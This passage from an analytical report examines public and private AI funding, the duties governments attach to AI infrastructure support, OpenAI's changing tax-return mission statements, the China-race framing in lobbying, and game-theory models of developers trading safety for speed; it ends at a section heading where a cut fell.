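or about 145 private dollars for every public one. This treats the pledge as a single year's money. If agencies spread it over five years, the ratio would be above 700 to one. The comparison is rough in other ways too, because the companies' figures include investment abroad and equipment that has little to do with AI, while the public figure leaves out military spending and the individual states.

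Kratsios said the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the space agency NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The money is therefore not an addition to the research budget. At the same hearing, lawmakers asked about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. In this case, treating AI as a race has coincided with more public money for AI and less for science as a whole.

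AI companies are paying for part of the Genesis Mission themselves. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 of them promised $2.4 billion in software and computing time, including $1 billion from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and $200 million from OpenAI. Counting those gifts at face value as public resources would bring the ratio down to about 100 to one. But computing time costs its seller less than the list price, and scientists who build their work around one company's tools may later buy more of them. Large teams applying for a $293 million round of Genesis grants needed a private partner, and companies were the largest group of participants in the first 278 awards, ahead of universities and national laboratories. The programme may still produce knowledge that everyone can use, depending on what the partners have to publish.

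The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is closer to a public utility. Researchers apply to it for computing time, data and models that their universities could not afford. It began as a pilot under President Biden, and in September 2026 it got a permanent home, an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with its counterpart in Texas (UC San Diego, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The centre connects researchers with computers, many of which belong to other organisations. The NSF gave UC San Diego nearly $60 million for the centre and a national data platform (Hoke 2026, *Building the Future of AI Accessibility*). Of that, $24.5 million is for the data platform, which leaves about $35 million for the centre.

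In August the NSF also launched a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs, beginning with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). The NSF says the hubs will serve researchers, students and educators through partnerships that include state and local governments. These are clear public-good goals, but the funding is tiny compared with what the companies spend.

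Europe relies more on public ownership. European states jointly bought supercomputers for research and have since adapted them to train AI models. These "AI factories" also provide data and support staff. At least thirteen were due to be running by 2026, according to the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the power of large technology companies. A €20 billion initiative to build much larger "gigafactories" also depends on private investors.

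### What nine governments fund

Sitaraman and Parek's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) is the broadest comparison of such programmes. It covers any government effort to develop chips, computing, models (including their training data) or applications, but excludes regulation and open-source projects without state backing. The table summarises its cases as of May 2025.

| Government | What it funds | Who owns or runs it | Who may use it |
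|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Supercomputers, with £500 million in the first stage | Universities host them | Researchers |
| Canada | Three research institutes, and C$2 billion for computing | Institutes, public research networks and subsidised companies | Researchers and small businesses |
| China | Chip makers, start-ups and a national computing network | State bodies, and companies in which the state often holds shares | Researchers and companies |
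| European Union | Nine supercomputers | A coalition of states | Researchers and start-ups |
| India | Time on more than 18,000 chips, plus datasets and language models | The companies that supply the chips keep them | Participants in the programme, at a discount |
| Japan | A supercomputer for AI, and Japanese-language models | A public research institute runs the computer | Public and private research groups, for a fee |
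| Singapore | A supercomputing centre, and models for Southeast Asian languages | The state, with universities | Publicly funded research (80 percent) and companies (20 percent) |
| United Arab Emirates | The Falcon language models, and state-linked technology companies | A state research institute owns Falcon; companies own the data centres | Anyone can download Falcon; companies sell the computing |
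| United States | The NAIRR pilot and national laboratories | Federal agencies and donor companies | Researchers who apply |

Very little of this is for the general public. A nurse or shopkeeper in most of these countries could not use the national AI computer, but could use a company's chatbot, often for free. Commercial products therefore give far more people access to AI than public programmes do. However, a company can withdraw its product or raise the price at any time, whereas a public programme has to follow rules about who qualifies.

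Sitaraman and Parek sort the programmes into four approaches. A government can buy or accept services from companies, fund networks of universities, invest in companies that it partly controls, or run its own service alongside private ones. Most governments mix these. They expect the first and third approaches to deepen inequality because private owners receive the returns. Sitaraman and Parek infer this from who owns what and do not measure incomes. Sitaraman has also long advocated public options. The study is therefore better evidence of what governments set up than of which approach works.

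### Japan's computer, Abu Dhabi's champion and OpenAI's partners

Japan's public supercomputer, the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, sells computing time much like a utility. A research group applies online, describes its project and buys points to pay for the time. In 2025 a point cost ¥220, and the smallest purchase was 1,000 points, or about $1,400. Groups could also earn points by publishing their data. No group could buy more than 600,000 points in a year, which kept a rich company from taking over the machine. Thousands have used it, for work that includes mathematics and drug development.

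A country that owns a computer can still depend on foreign companies. Singapore built its models for Southeast Asian languages on top of models from Meta and Google because, as Sitaraman and Parek explain, it has too few people and too small an economy to develop its own from scratch. The designers of Britain's public computing programme worried about dependence on chipmakers, and chose Intel over Nvidia for a machine in Cambridge because Nvidia's software ties its users to Nvidia's hardware.

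The United Arab Emirates has built up G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, as a national champion. Its chairman is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. This arrangement lets the state move fast and hire from all over the world, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a decision serves the public or the owners. Public and private interests are also hard to separate in China. Sitaraman and Parek cite research which found that Chinese companies given access to government surveillance data to build tools for the state went on to develop commercial products faster. A public resource helped private businesses, and the people whose data was used had no say.

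Other governments have turned to foreign suppliers. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers to help governments build data centres at home and adapt ChatGPT for their citizens. In return, the company wants partner countries to invest in Stargate, its data-centre venture. The programme's first partner was the Emirates, where G42 agreed to build a large site for OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle to operate.

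People call such deals sovereign AI, a term that the AI Now Institute traces to Nvidia. Nvidia benefits from the idea because each country that wants its own AI needs its own chips, and sales to governments make the company less dependent on a few large American customers. A country with a data centre on its own soil is still not sovereign over its AI if a foreign company controls the model and a foreign government controls the supply of chips, though the data centre gives it some protection, for example if an undersea cable is cut. The June export controls on Anthropic's models showed how quickly the US government can cut customers off, and a ban on American AI data centres abroad would be a further risk for the partners.

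Still, a small country may be right to take such a deal. It can get a much better model within months than it could train in years, and hospitals and schools would benefit whoever owned it. The contract then matters because it determines whether the government can move its data and software to another supplier, and what it gets if the service stops.

### What governments give and what they ask for

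Companies pay for most AI infrastructure, but with a good deal of public help. The American examples below include chip makers and power plants because data centres cannot run without them.

| Support | Example | Duty attached |
|---|---|---|
| Land | In 2025 the Energy Department offered data-centre builders sites at its laboratories | Lease terms. Trump revoked Biden's order requiring clean power for such projects |
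| Permits | Trump's July 2025 order told agencies to speed up their reviews | Ordinary environmental law |
| Power | In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked regulators to speed up grid connections for large users | Seven companies later made a voluntary pledge to cover their own power needs |
| Purchases | Agencies buy chatbots and cloud computing | Security and performance terms in each contract |
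| Loans | A $1 billion federal loan in November 2025 to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy | Repayment with interest |
| Equity | The government took about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel in August 2025 | No duty to serve the public. Taxpayers gain if the shares rise |
| Grants | The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidises chip factories | Limits on expanding in China, and a share of unexpected profits on the largest grants |

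Most of these duties protect the taxpayer, the grid or the country's lead over China. Hardly any require a company to serve particular people, charge them a fair price or share what it learns. Designation as critical infrastructure would not change that by itself.

Other governments have asked for more. India's programme requires companies that provide chips to offer them at reduced rates for an initial 36 months. This secured prices below the world level, but choosing the cheapest bidders raised fears that researchers would get chips near the end of their useful lives. India also lets the winners of its AI competitions keep their intellectual property, provided the government can use the product for four years. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, has proposed giving AI companies free use of public supercomputers in exchange for share options, royalties or dividends,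 which would pay for upkeep and more machines.

### What railways, telephone companies and power companies owed

American governments used to demand much more of the private companies that built national infrastructure. Many railways that received federal land in the nineteenth century had to carry troops and government freight at a discount, and Congress ended the last of these discounts only in 1946. From 1887 federal law also required interstate railways to publish their rates, keep them "just and reasonable" and avoid favouring one customer over another. These are duties of *common carriage*, which requires a company to serve every customer on fair terms.

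Telephone companies had similar duties, and the Communications Act of 1934 added the aim of reaching everyone in the country, later called *universal service*. Carriers now pay into a fund that supports rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. In 1956, the dominant company, AT&T, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, to other American companies, mostly without charge.

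Regulators traditionally limit an electricity company's prices by working out how much revenue it may collect:

R = C + rB

C is its running costs, B is the value of its plant and wires after depreciation, and r is a fair rate of return. A company with $2 billion in costs, $10 billion in plant and wires, and an allowed return of 8 percent could collect $2.8 billion a year.

Applying this formula to AI would be a mistake for now. Power companies accepted price control in exchange for a local monopoly, while AI companies still compete on price. The formula also rewards a company for owning more equipment, and AI chips go out of date in a few years, so customers could pay for data centres that nobody needed. Shareholders carry that risk now.

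Common carriage, a duty to serve everyone, fits better because the few companies that supply models to other businesses also sell products of their own, so they have a motive to give rivals worse terms. Railways that owned coal mines had the same motive, and in 1906 Congress restricted them from carrying goods they had produced themselves. Common carriers could always refuse dangerous cargo, and an AI company could likewise refuse to help criminals. It would have to apply the same published rules to every customer and give a reason for turning someone away.

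The June 2026 order's clause on security tools for rural hospitals and other small operators slightly resembles universal service, but it has no fund like the one for telephones.

### Do companies profit from the language of national interest?

The AI Now Institute argues that the idea of a race with China benefits American AI companies. It brings them government support at home and business from other countries that fear falling behind. It also lets them describe regulation as harmful to the nation and helps make them too strategically important to fail. The institute says that lobbyists used the China argument against a federal data protection law, a set of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. Since then, in its account, the use of the argument has shifted from blocking rules to winning subsidies, investment and export controls, a change that began under Biden. OpenAI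 has presented a looser reading of copyright law as a matter of national security.

This is good evidence that companies invoke the national interest when it suits them, but weaker evidence that doing so decides the outcome. The data protection bill also faced a dispute, unrelated to China, over whether it should override stronger state laws. As the institute acknowledges, rivalry does not always benefit companies, since the chip controls closed off foreign markets to some, such as Nvidia and Oracle.

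The best reply to the institute is that most governments could not afford to match private spending on AI. The four companies' spending plans for 2026 come to about three quarters of the US defence budget of roughly $1 trillion. No government has proposed spending anything like that on public AI. Even governments that talk about independence look for private capital. President Macron announced around €110 billion in investment pledges for French AI in February 2025. Sitaraman and Parek, who favour public options, accept that contracts with companies bring results sooner and that public services need large and lasting budgets. Private funding also means that shareholders will take the first losses if the boom ends badly.

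They may not take all of them, though. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than their operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026, and technology companies are increasingly borrowing to build. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this borrowing could make loans more expensive for other businesses, and that a slump in the technology giants could spread through the economy. A government that had called these companies vital to the nation would find it hard to let one collapse.

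A public programme can be useful without matching $740 billion. A university laboratory studying why models fail needs steady access to a modest number of chips, and the Japanese machine shows that a state can provide it. Data centres are expensive enough to justify letting private companies build most of them. But governments that give these companies land, quick permits and cheap loans should ask for fair access in return, since that condition would cost the treasury very little.

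## How the language of AI companies and lawmakers has changed

Governments ask AI companies for little openness in return for land, permits and loans, but OpenAI once promised to be very open in order to get a tax exemption. In its 2016 application for charitable status, it told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that it "does not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment" and that its research would be free to everyone, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. In its 2025 suggestions to the White House for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules so that the United States could beat China.

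Comparing such texts shows how the reasons an organisation gives publicly have changed, but OpenAI had good reason to stress different things to the tax authorities and the White House. A change in wording is more significant when an organisation is writing to the same reader on the same form.

### OpenAI's mission on its tax returns

American charities must describe their mission each year on a tax return, which an officer signs under penalty of perjury. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, notes that the IRS can use this description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. In its first return, for 2016 (available through Siviq, a website that republishes IRS data), OpenAI promised to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity as a whole and to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

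| Tax year | Promise to share openly | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Safety wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Yes | Yes | OpenAI will "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2018–2020 | No | Yes | The same |
| 2021 | No | Yes | OpenAI will itself "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022–2023 | No | Yes | The 2021 wording, plus AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
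| 2024 | No | No | None |

The first promise OpenAI dropped was to share openly. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* shows that this promise is missing from the tax return for 2018, which OpenAI signed on 15 November 2019. By then, OpenAI had released in full the language model it withheld earlier that year, set up its profit-making arm and taken $1 billion from Microsoft.

OpenAI gave safety as its reason for publishing less. In its April 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, it said it still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Some of its leaders had doubted the promise from the beginning. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote in an email that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and that it was fine not to share the science.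 OpenAI released the email in 2024 during a dispute with Elon Musk. Sutskever sent it well before OpenAI filed its first return, so the promise may never have been as firm as it looked.

The timing also fits a profit motive. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* lists contributions to the charity of $49.9 million in 2018, $33.6 million in 2019, $2.7 million in 2020 and $3,066 in 2021. OpenAI was now raising money through the new company instead, from investors who expected a return and stood to lose if competitors could copy its methods. OpenAI dropped the promise before donations collapsed, so a shortage of donors did not prompt the edit, but a plan to replace them with investors might have.

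OpenAI's tax filings continued to include its promise about financial return long after its practice had changed. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 describes the organisation on the first page as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and on the second as controlling a "capped-profit company" meant to attract investment. The phrase about financial return was still in the 2023 filing, which OpenAI signed in November 2024. It was missing from the next one, signed on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after OpenAI completed a restructuring that gave investors conventional shares. Profit is the obvious explanation for the deletion, but it came six years after OpenAI created the capped-profit company, which means that a mission statement is a poor guide to when an organisation changed its behaviour.

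The same edit removed "safely", a word OpenAI had added only for 2022, although it had mentioned "safe AI technology" from the start. Fortune (2026) linked the removal to the restructuring and wrongly reported that the word had been in every earlier return. The sentence that replaced the old mission, to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", comes almost word for word from the opening of the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI did not write it for its new shareholders. Elsewhere in the same return, OpenAI still refers to building AI that "safely benefits humanity". Delaware's attorney general had also agreed to the restructuring on terms that require directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial returns in decisions about safety.

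Until 2023 OpenAI also said it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", and the loss of that phrase deserves more attention. The new sentence commits OpenAI to much less, because a technology can benefit all of humanity and still make a few people far richer than the rest.

Rivalry with China is the explanation that fits the dates least well. None of the mission statements mentions China, the United States or national security. OpenAI strengthened its safety wording in the first return to cover a period after the chip controls of October 2022. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and the Action Plan came out in July, so the dates alone don't rule out rivalry as a reason for the cuts that November, but the restructuring is a closer and more direct explanation. OpenAI did have links with the security state by then, but they appear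 in other parts of the return. It lists Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, as a director, and its achievements for 2024 include a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States built the first atomic bomb, on the safe use of AI in biology.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press that the company's mission had stayed the same and only the way of carrying it out had evolved. Bourgeois also pointed out that OpenAI offers many of its products for free. Free access benefits the public, and ChatGPT has reached more people than any research paper, but a free chatbot doesn't show people how to build another one, as a published paper does.

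### Counting words in 454 documents

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, examined 454 documents that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote between December 2015 and July 2025. Of these, 424 were articles on its website and 30 were research publications. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one, and added up the mentions of each concept by year. They also used software to sort common phrases into topics, and read the articles that used the word "ethics" or had a safety tag.

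Only 16 of the 424 web articles (3.8 percent) used any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it only once. The article that used it most announced the appointment of a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. Of 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven used it in the text.

The 30 publications require more careful interpretation because Wilfley and colleagues chose them for containing the word. Before that selection, they found it in 31 of 180 publications (17.2 percent). Two of the three publications that used the word most had outside co-authors, so OpenAI's academic partners may account for part of the difference.

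These are the study's counts for the web articles in selected years:

| Concept | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0 | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Benefit humanity | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Governance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |
| Policy | 0 | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
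| Responsible | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Risk | 0 | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Safe | 0 | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Trustworthy | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 32 | 51 | 24 |

It is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from these numbers. Mentions of benefiting humanity rose from 1 in 2015 to 18 in 2024, which looks like an eighteenfold increase in public-good language. But OpenAI launched in December 2015 and published very little that year, so we need the rate:

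mentions per article = mentions ÷ number of articles

The number of mentions rose from 1 in 2015 to 18 in 2024, but the rate per article may have fallen. If OpenAI's only article in 2015 was its launch announcement, the rate that year was one mention per article. Wilfley and colleagues do not give yearly totals, but 424 articles over eleven calendar years average about 39 a year. If OpenAI published that many in 2024, the rate was 18 ÷ 39, or about 0.46, which is less than half the 2015 rate. If it published more, the rate was even lower.

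Comparing two concepts in the same year also allows for growing output, since longer and more frequent articles should raise both counts. OpenAI mentioned safety about 30 times for every mention of benefiting humanity in 2019 (121 ÷ 4) and about 38 times in 2024 (687 ÷ 18). By this measure, safety hardly displaced the older public-good language, though the ratio varies widely because the counts are small (it was 64 in 2022 and 21 in 2023). "Risk" grew much more, from 10 percent of the mentions of these nine concepts in 2019 to 28 percent in 2024.

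The counts also mix different meanings of the same word. Most of the 143 uses of "policy" in 2017 refer to the rule by which a machine-learning program chooses its next action, not to government policy. Some mentions of safety in 2019 refer to Safety Gym, which is OpenAI software. The "ethics" row probably counts articles instead of mentions, because it adds up to 16, while eleven articles with one mention each and five with two or three would give at least 21.

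Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI has folded ethics into safety and that this amounts to ethics-washing, the use of moral language to protect a reputation without accepting any real constraint. They have a point that the change leaves out some ethical questions, since engineers can test whether a model helps someone make a weapon but not who should profit from automation. But how often a company uses the word "ethics" doesn't show whether it discusses or acts on issues such as fairness or harm to children. To show ethics-washing, researchers would have to compare OpenAI's words with its conduct, as Wilfley and colleagues recommend for future work.

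The study offers little evidence about the effect of rivalry. None of the nine concepts counted by year concerns China, democracy or national security. The documents include an OpenAI article from October 2024 about its approach to national security, but Wilfley and colleagues cite it only for the phrase "ethical standards". They have published their code, so someone could run the same counts for "China" or "adversary" and see whether those words spread after the chip controls or after DeepSeek's release. Talk of safety on OpenAI's website increased sixfold between 2022, when the controls and ChatGPT both arrived, and 2023, so the website does not show rivalry making the company care less about safety.

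### What executives write and senators repeat

Essays by the people who run and finance AI companies show a different trend. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, studied 14 texts that members of this "AI executive elite" published between 2017 and 2025. The doctrine in the title is an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complex social problems. Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that supported or questioned this belief, noted how the writers responded to worries about AI, and turned the labels into two scores. If P is the amount of support for the doctrine in a text and A the amount of opposition, then

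adherence = P − A

balance = 100 × (the smaller of P and A) ÷ (the larger)

An essay with P = 40 and A = 10 has an adherence of 30 and a balance of 25 percent, which makes it fairly one-sided. With P = 40 and A = 38, adherence is 2 but balance is 95 percent, because the writer is arguing both sides. Adherence alone would not distinguish that essay from one that barely discussed the subject.

The executives disagreed considerably, and their views became more polarised after ChatGPT's release, though faith in technology increased overall. Pérez-Urbina also found that writers often acknowledged a risk and then proposed more technology as the remedy. This could explain why OpenAI's website mentioned safety much more often even as executives grew more enthusiastic, since people who believe more AI can fix a risk can treat that risk as a reason to build more of it.

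The fourteen texts span eight years, with only a handful on each side of ChatGPT's release, so one unusually fervent essay could move the average. Pérez-Urbina uses the scores to decide which texts deserve a closer reading, and they can't support much more than that. They also measure faith in technology rather than nationalism. A text predicting that AI will cure every disease would score high even if it never mentioned a country.

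In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies are building a technology that serves the country's interests and carries its values. Leach calls the third belief *AI nationalism*.

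Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told senators they had to balance concerns about security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects faked media, warned them against adopting China's "state-driven approach" to regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese developers were building the Communist Party's values into their systems, and wanted AI that strengthened open societies.

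These are separate arguments, and only Dally's clearly belongs to the race frame. Gupta was arguing about what kind of rules a democracy should have, and still agreed that "something needs to be done". Coons's worry could justify stricter regulation, such as requiring companies to disclose the values they train into a model. Talk of American leadership evidently did not yet mean opposition to regulation. At the first of these hearings, in May 2023, Altman proposed that a new federal agency license the most powerful models.

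Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the industry's share was either 48 or 63 percent. Ten witnesses came from industry, and the paper gives the total as 21 in one place and 16 in another. Leach also gives typical quotations without counting how often each theme came up, and all six hearings took place within about 16 months. The study shows that senators of the party then in control were comfortable with nationalist language about AI, but not that they used it more than before or that they would have passed a law without it.

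### The China argument in lobbying

For a longer history of the race frame, we have to rely on journalism. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it back to 2017 and draws on a longer, then unpublished academic paper. The article discloses that Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that once gave OpenAI $30 million and also financed some of the policy groups in the story.

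Talk of an AI race with China took hold in Washington in 2017, after China published its plan to lead the world in AI. That year, according to the New Yorker, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI was then a charity with an income of $33 million, and it told the IRS that it had no need to generate a financial return. So talk of a race was useful to OpenAI even before it had shareholders, because a charity also needs a lot of money to build advanced AI.

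In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg cited competition with China to resist regulation. The Senate had called him to testify after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told senators that if they restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. Two years earlier, he had jogged in Tiananmen Square in a publicity stunt to win over the Chinese government.

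The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave the argument official backing in 2021. Congress had set up the commission, and a former chief executive of Google, Eric Schmidt, chaired it. Its members wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI, and they wanted tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's request for AI money little more than doubled, from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. The chip controls came in October 2022, and according to Transformer, several officials who worked on them had links to the commission or to allied think tanks.

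The commission also supported a public good. In 2020 it recommended a national research infrastructure to "democratize" access to AI, which led to the National AI Research Resource. Leach is sceptical of the proposal, arguing that it directs public money towards research that suits the industry. But the resource helps university researchers, and fear of China helped bring it about.

SB 1047, a California bill debated in 2024, would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety. A campaign website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but there is little evidence that the argument about China was the reason. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them for anything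 risky. American companies were divided over the bill, as they would be over Executive Order 14409 two years later. OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk supported it.

By 2025 the argument that America had to beat China in AI was widespread. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". When the White House asked for ideas for its Action Plan, it received more than 10,000 comments. The publication Transformer found that OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and linked it to every proposal, including those on data centres, more use of AI by government and freer use of copyrighted material. Anthropic also wrote about national security, but asked for tighter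 chip controls and for government testing of AI models for dangerous abilities. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, which raised over $100 million to oppose, among other things, policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

The White House accepted only some of these requests. The finished plan supported faster construction and wider government use of AI, as OpenAI had wanted, but left out copyright. It also recommended stronger enforcement of chip controls, closer to Anthropic's view, though Trump later relaxed some of those controls. The policies a company requests in the name of beating China usually match its business interests. Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese models, wants to stop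 China from getting them. Both companies describe AI as a race with China, so that language is a poor guide to which policy a speaker will support.

### Do the speakers believe it?

The people making the argument may still be sincere. Transformer itself accepts that some of them are true believers with legitimate concerns. China's government censors chatbots and openly plans to lead in AI, and a reasonable person could fear its dominance without owning shares in an American company. The officials who imposed the chip controls had no products to sell. During the Biden administration, Axios reporters found that every background conversation with senior officials about AI came back to China.

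A good test of sincerity is whether people hold to a view when it costs them money. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies under majority Chinese ownership and gave up the revenue, which suggests that its leaders meant what they wrote. The test is less clear for the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI. Soon afterwards he started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now manages over $1.5 billion, which he could have done whether or not he believed the essay.

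Altman may have sincerely believed in 2017 that China had an AGI project, but no evidence of one has become public since. The fear has some basis, since China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI, but that wording falls well short of describing a crash programme.

The language can affect other countries regardless of what its speakers believe. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

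## What formal models and strategic arguments predict

Game theory can help work out how talk of a race could make AI more dangerous even if the technology stays the same. A modeller gives each competitor a set of choices, assigns a value to each outcome, and looks for a combination of choices that no competitor would want to change on its own. The conclusions depend on the assigned values, so a model can show how rivalry might weaken safety but not whether it has done so.

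### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents an influential early model in which several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

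Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. The second team can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it, because the leader's AI works with probability s. Or it can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just under s − d, which is worth about s − d. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake, and it reaches that limit when the two options are worth the same:

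s − d = s(1 − e), so s = d/e

If d is larger than e, the leader can afford complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without spelling out the comparison. With a lead of d = 0.2, it produces these results:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (d/e) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

For example, if e = 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, the second team gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by letting the leader win and at most 0.2 by overtaking, so it doesn't try to overtake. If the leader had chosen a safety of 0.6, the second team would have overtaken it, because it would have got 0.3 by letting the leader win and up to 0.4 by overtaking.

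### Why words could matter

The rows of that table differ only in how much each team minds losing. A speech that convinces a laboratory or government that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe therefore raises the risk of disaster, even if the speech is wrong and no budget or law changes. People have reason to put e close to 1 if they expect the winner to gain weapons that nobody can counter, and near 0 if they think of AI as a technology like electricity. But rhetoric has this effect only on people who believe it, so a slogan that a company uses to win subsidies may not change its own engineers' enmity.

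Enmity can also exist between companies, since a company that would lose its customers to a competitor cares who wins. The model treats domestic and foreign rivals alike, and races with more teams are more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, every team knows all of them and e = 1, the average risk is 83 percent with two teams and 92 percent with five. Competition among American companies could therefore create this danger even without China. Later work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, similarly found that splitting an industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed.

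Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams or merging them. For AI companies, these remedies could conflict. Merging the American laboratories into a national project would leave fewer teams, but if China saw the project as a bid for dominance, enmity between the two remaining teams might rise.

### How close the finish line seems

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds time to the problem by modelling a race over many rounds. Developers compete for a large prize and earn smaller sums along the way. Unsafe developers save the cost of precautions and move v times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned. Developers tend to copy whichever behaviour earns more.

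When the prize is large and near, it outweighs everything else. Two safe developers share it, and so do two unsafe ones, who finish v times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. Both do better by being safe if v(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/v

But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if the risk is higher still:

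p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent:

| Chance of a setback | Best for the developers as a group | What most of them end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

With a 60 percent chance of a setback, two unsafe developers earn 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 for every 1 that two safe developers earn, yet unsafe behaviour still becomes dominant. Regulation helps in this middle range of risk. At higher risk it changes nothing, and at lower risk it makes the developers worse off. When the prize is far away, the smaller earnings along the way matter more and safe developers usually do well, although Han and colleagues found cases where encouraging risk would raise average earnings.

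Policymakers should be careful with that last result and with the bottom zone, because "social welfare" in this model means the average benefit to the developers. An extension lets a setback hurt other developers in the race, but it leaves out people outside the race, such as hospital patients and bank customers. The model therefore can't show that the public gains when companies skip precautions. It is more useful on timing, as it implies that telling developers powerful AI is only a year or two away could push them towards unsafe behaviour even if their enmity stayed the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) has since tested a similar race with human players.

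### Stopping if the other side stops

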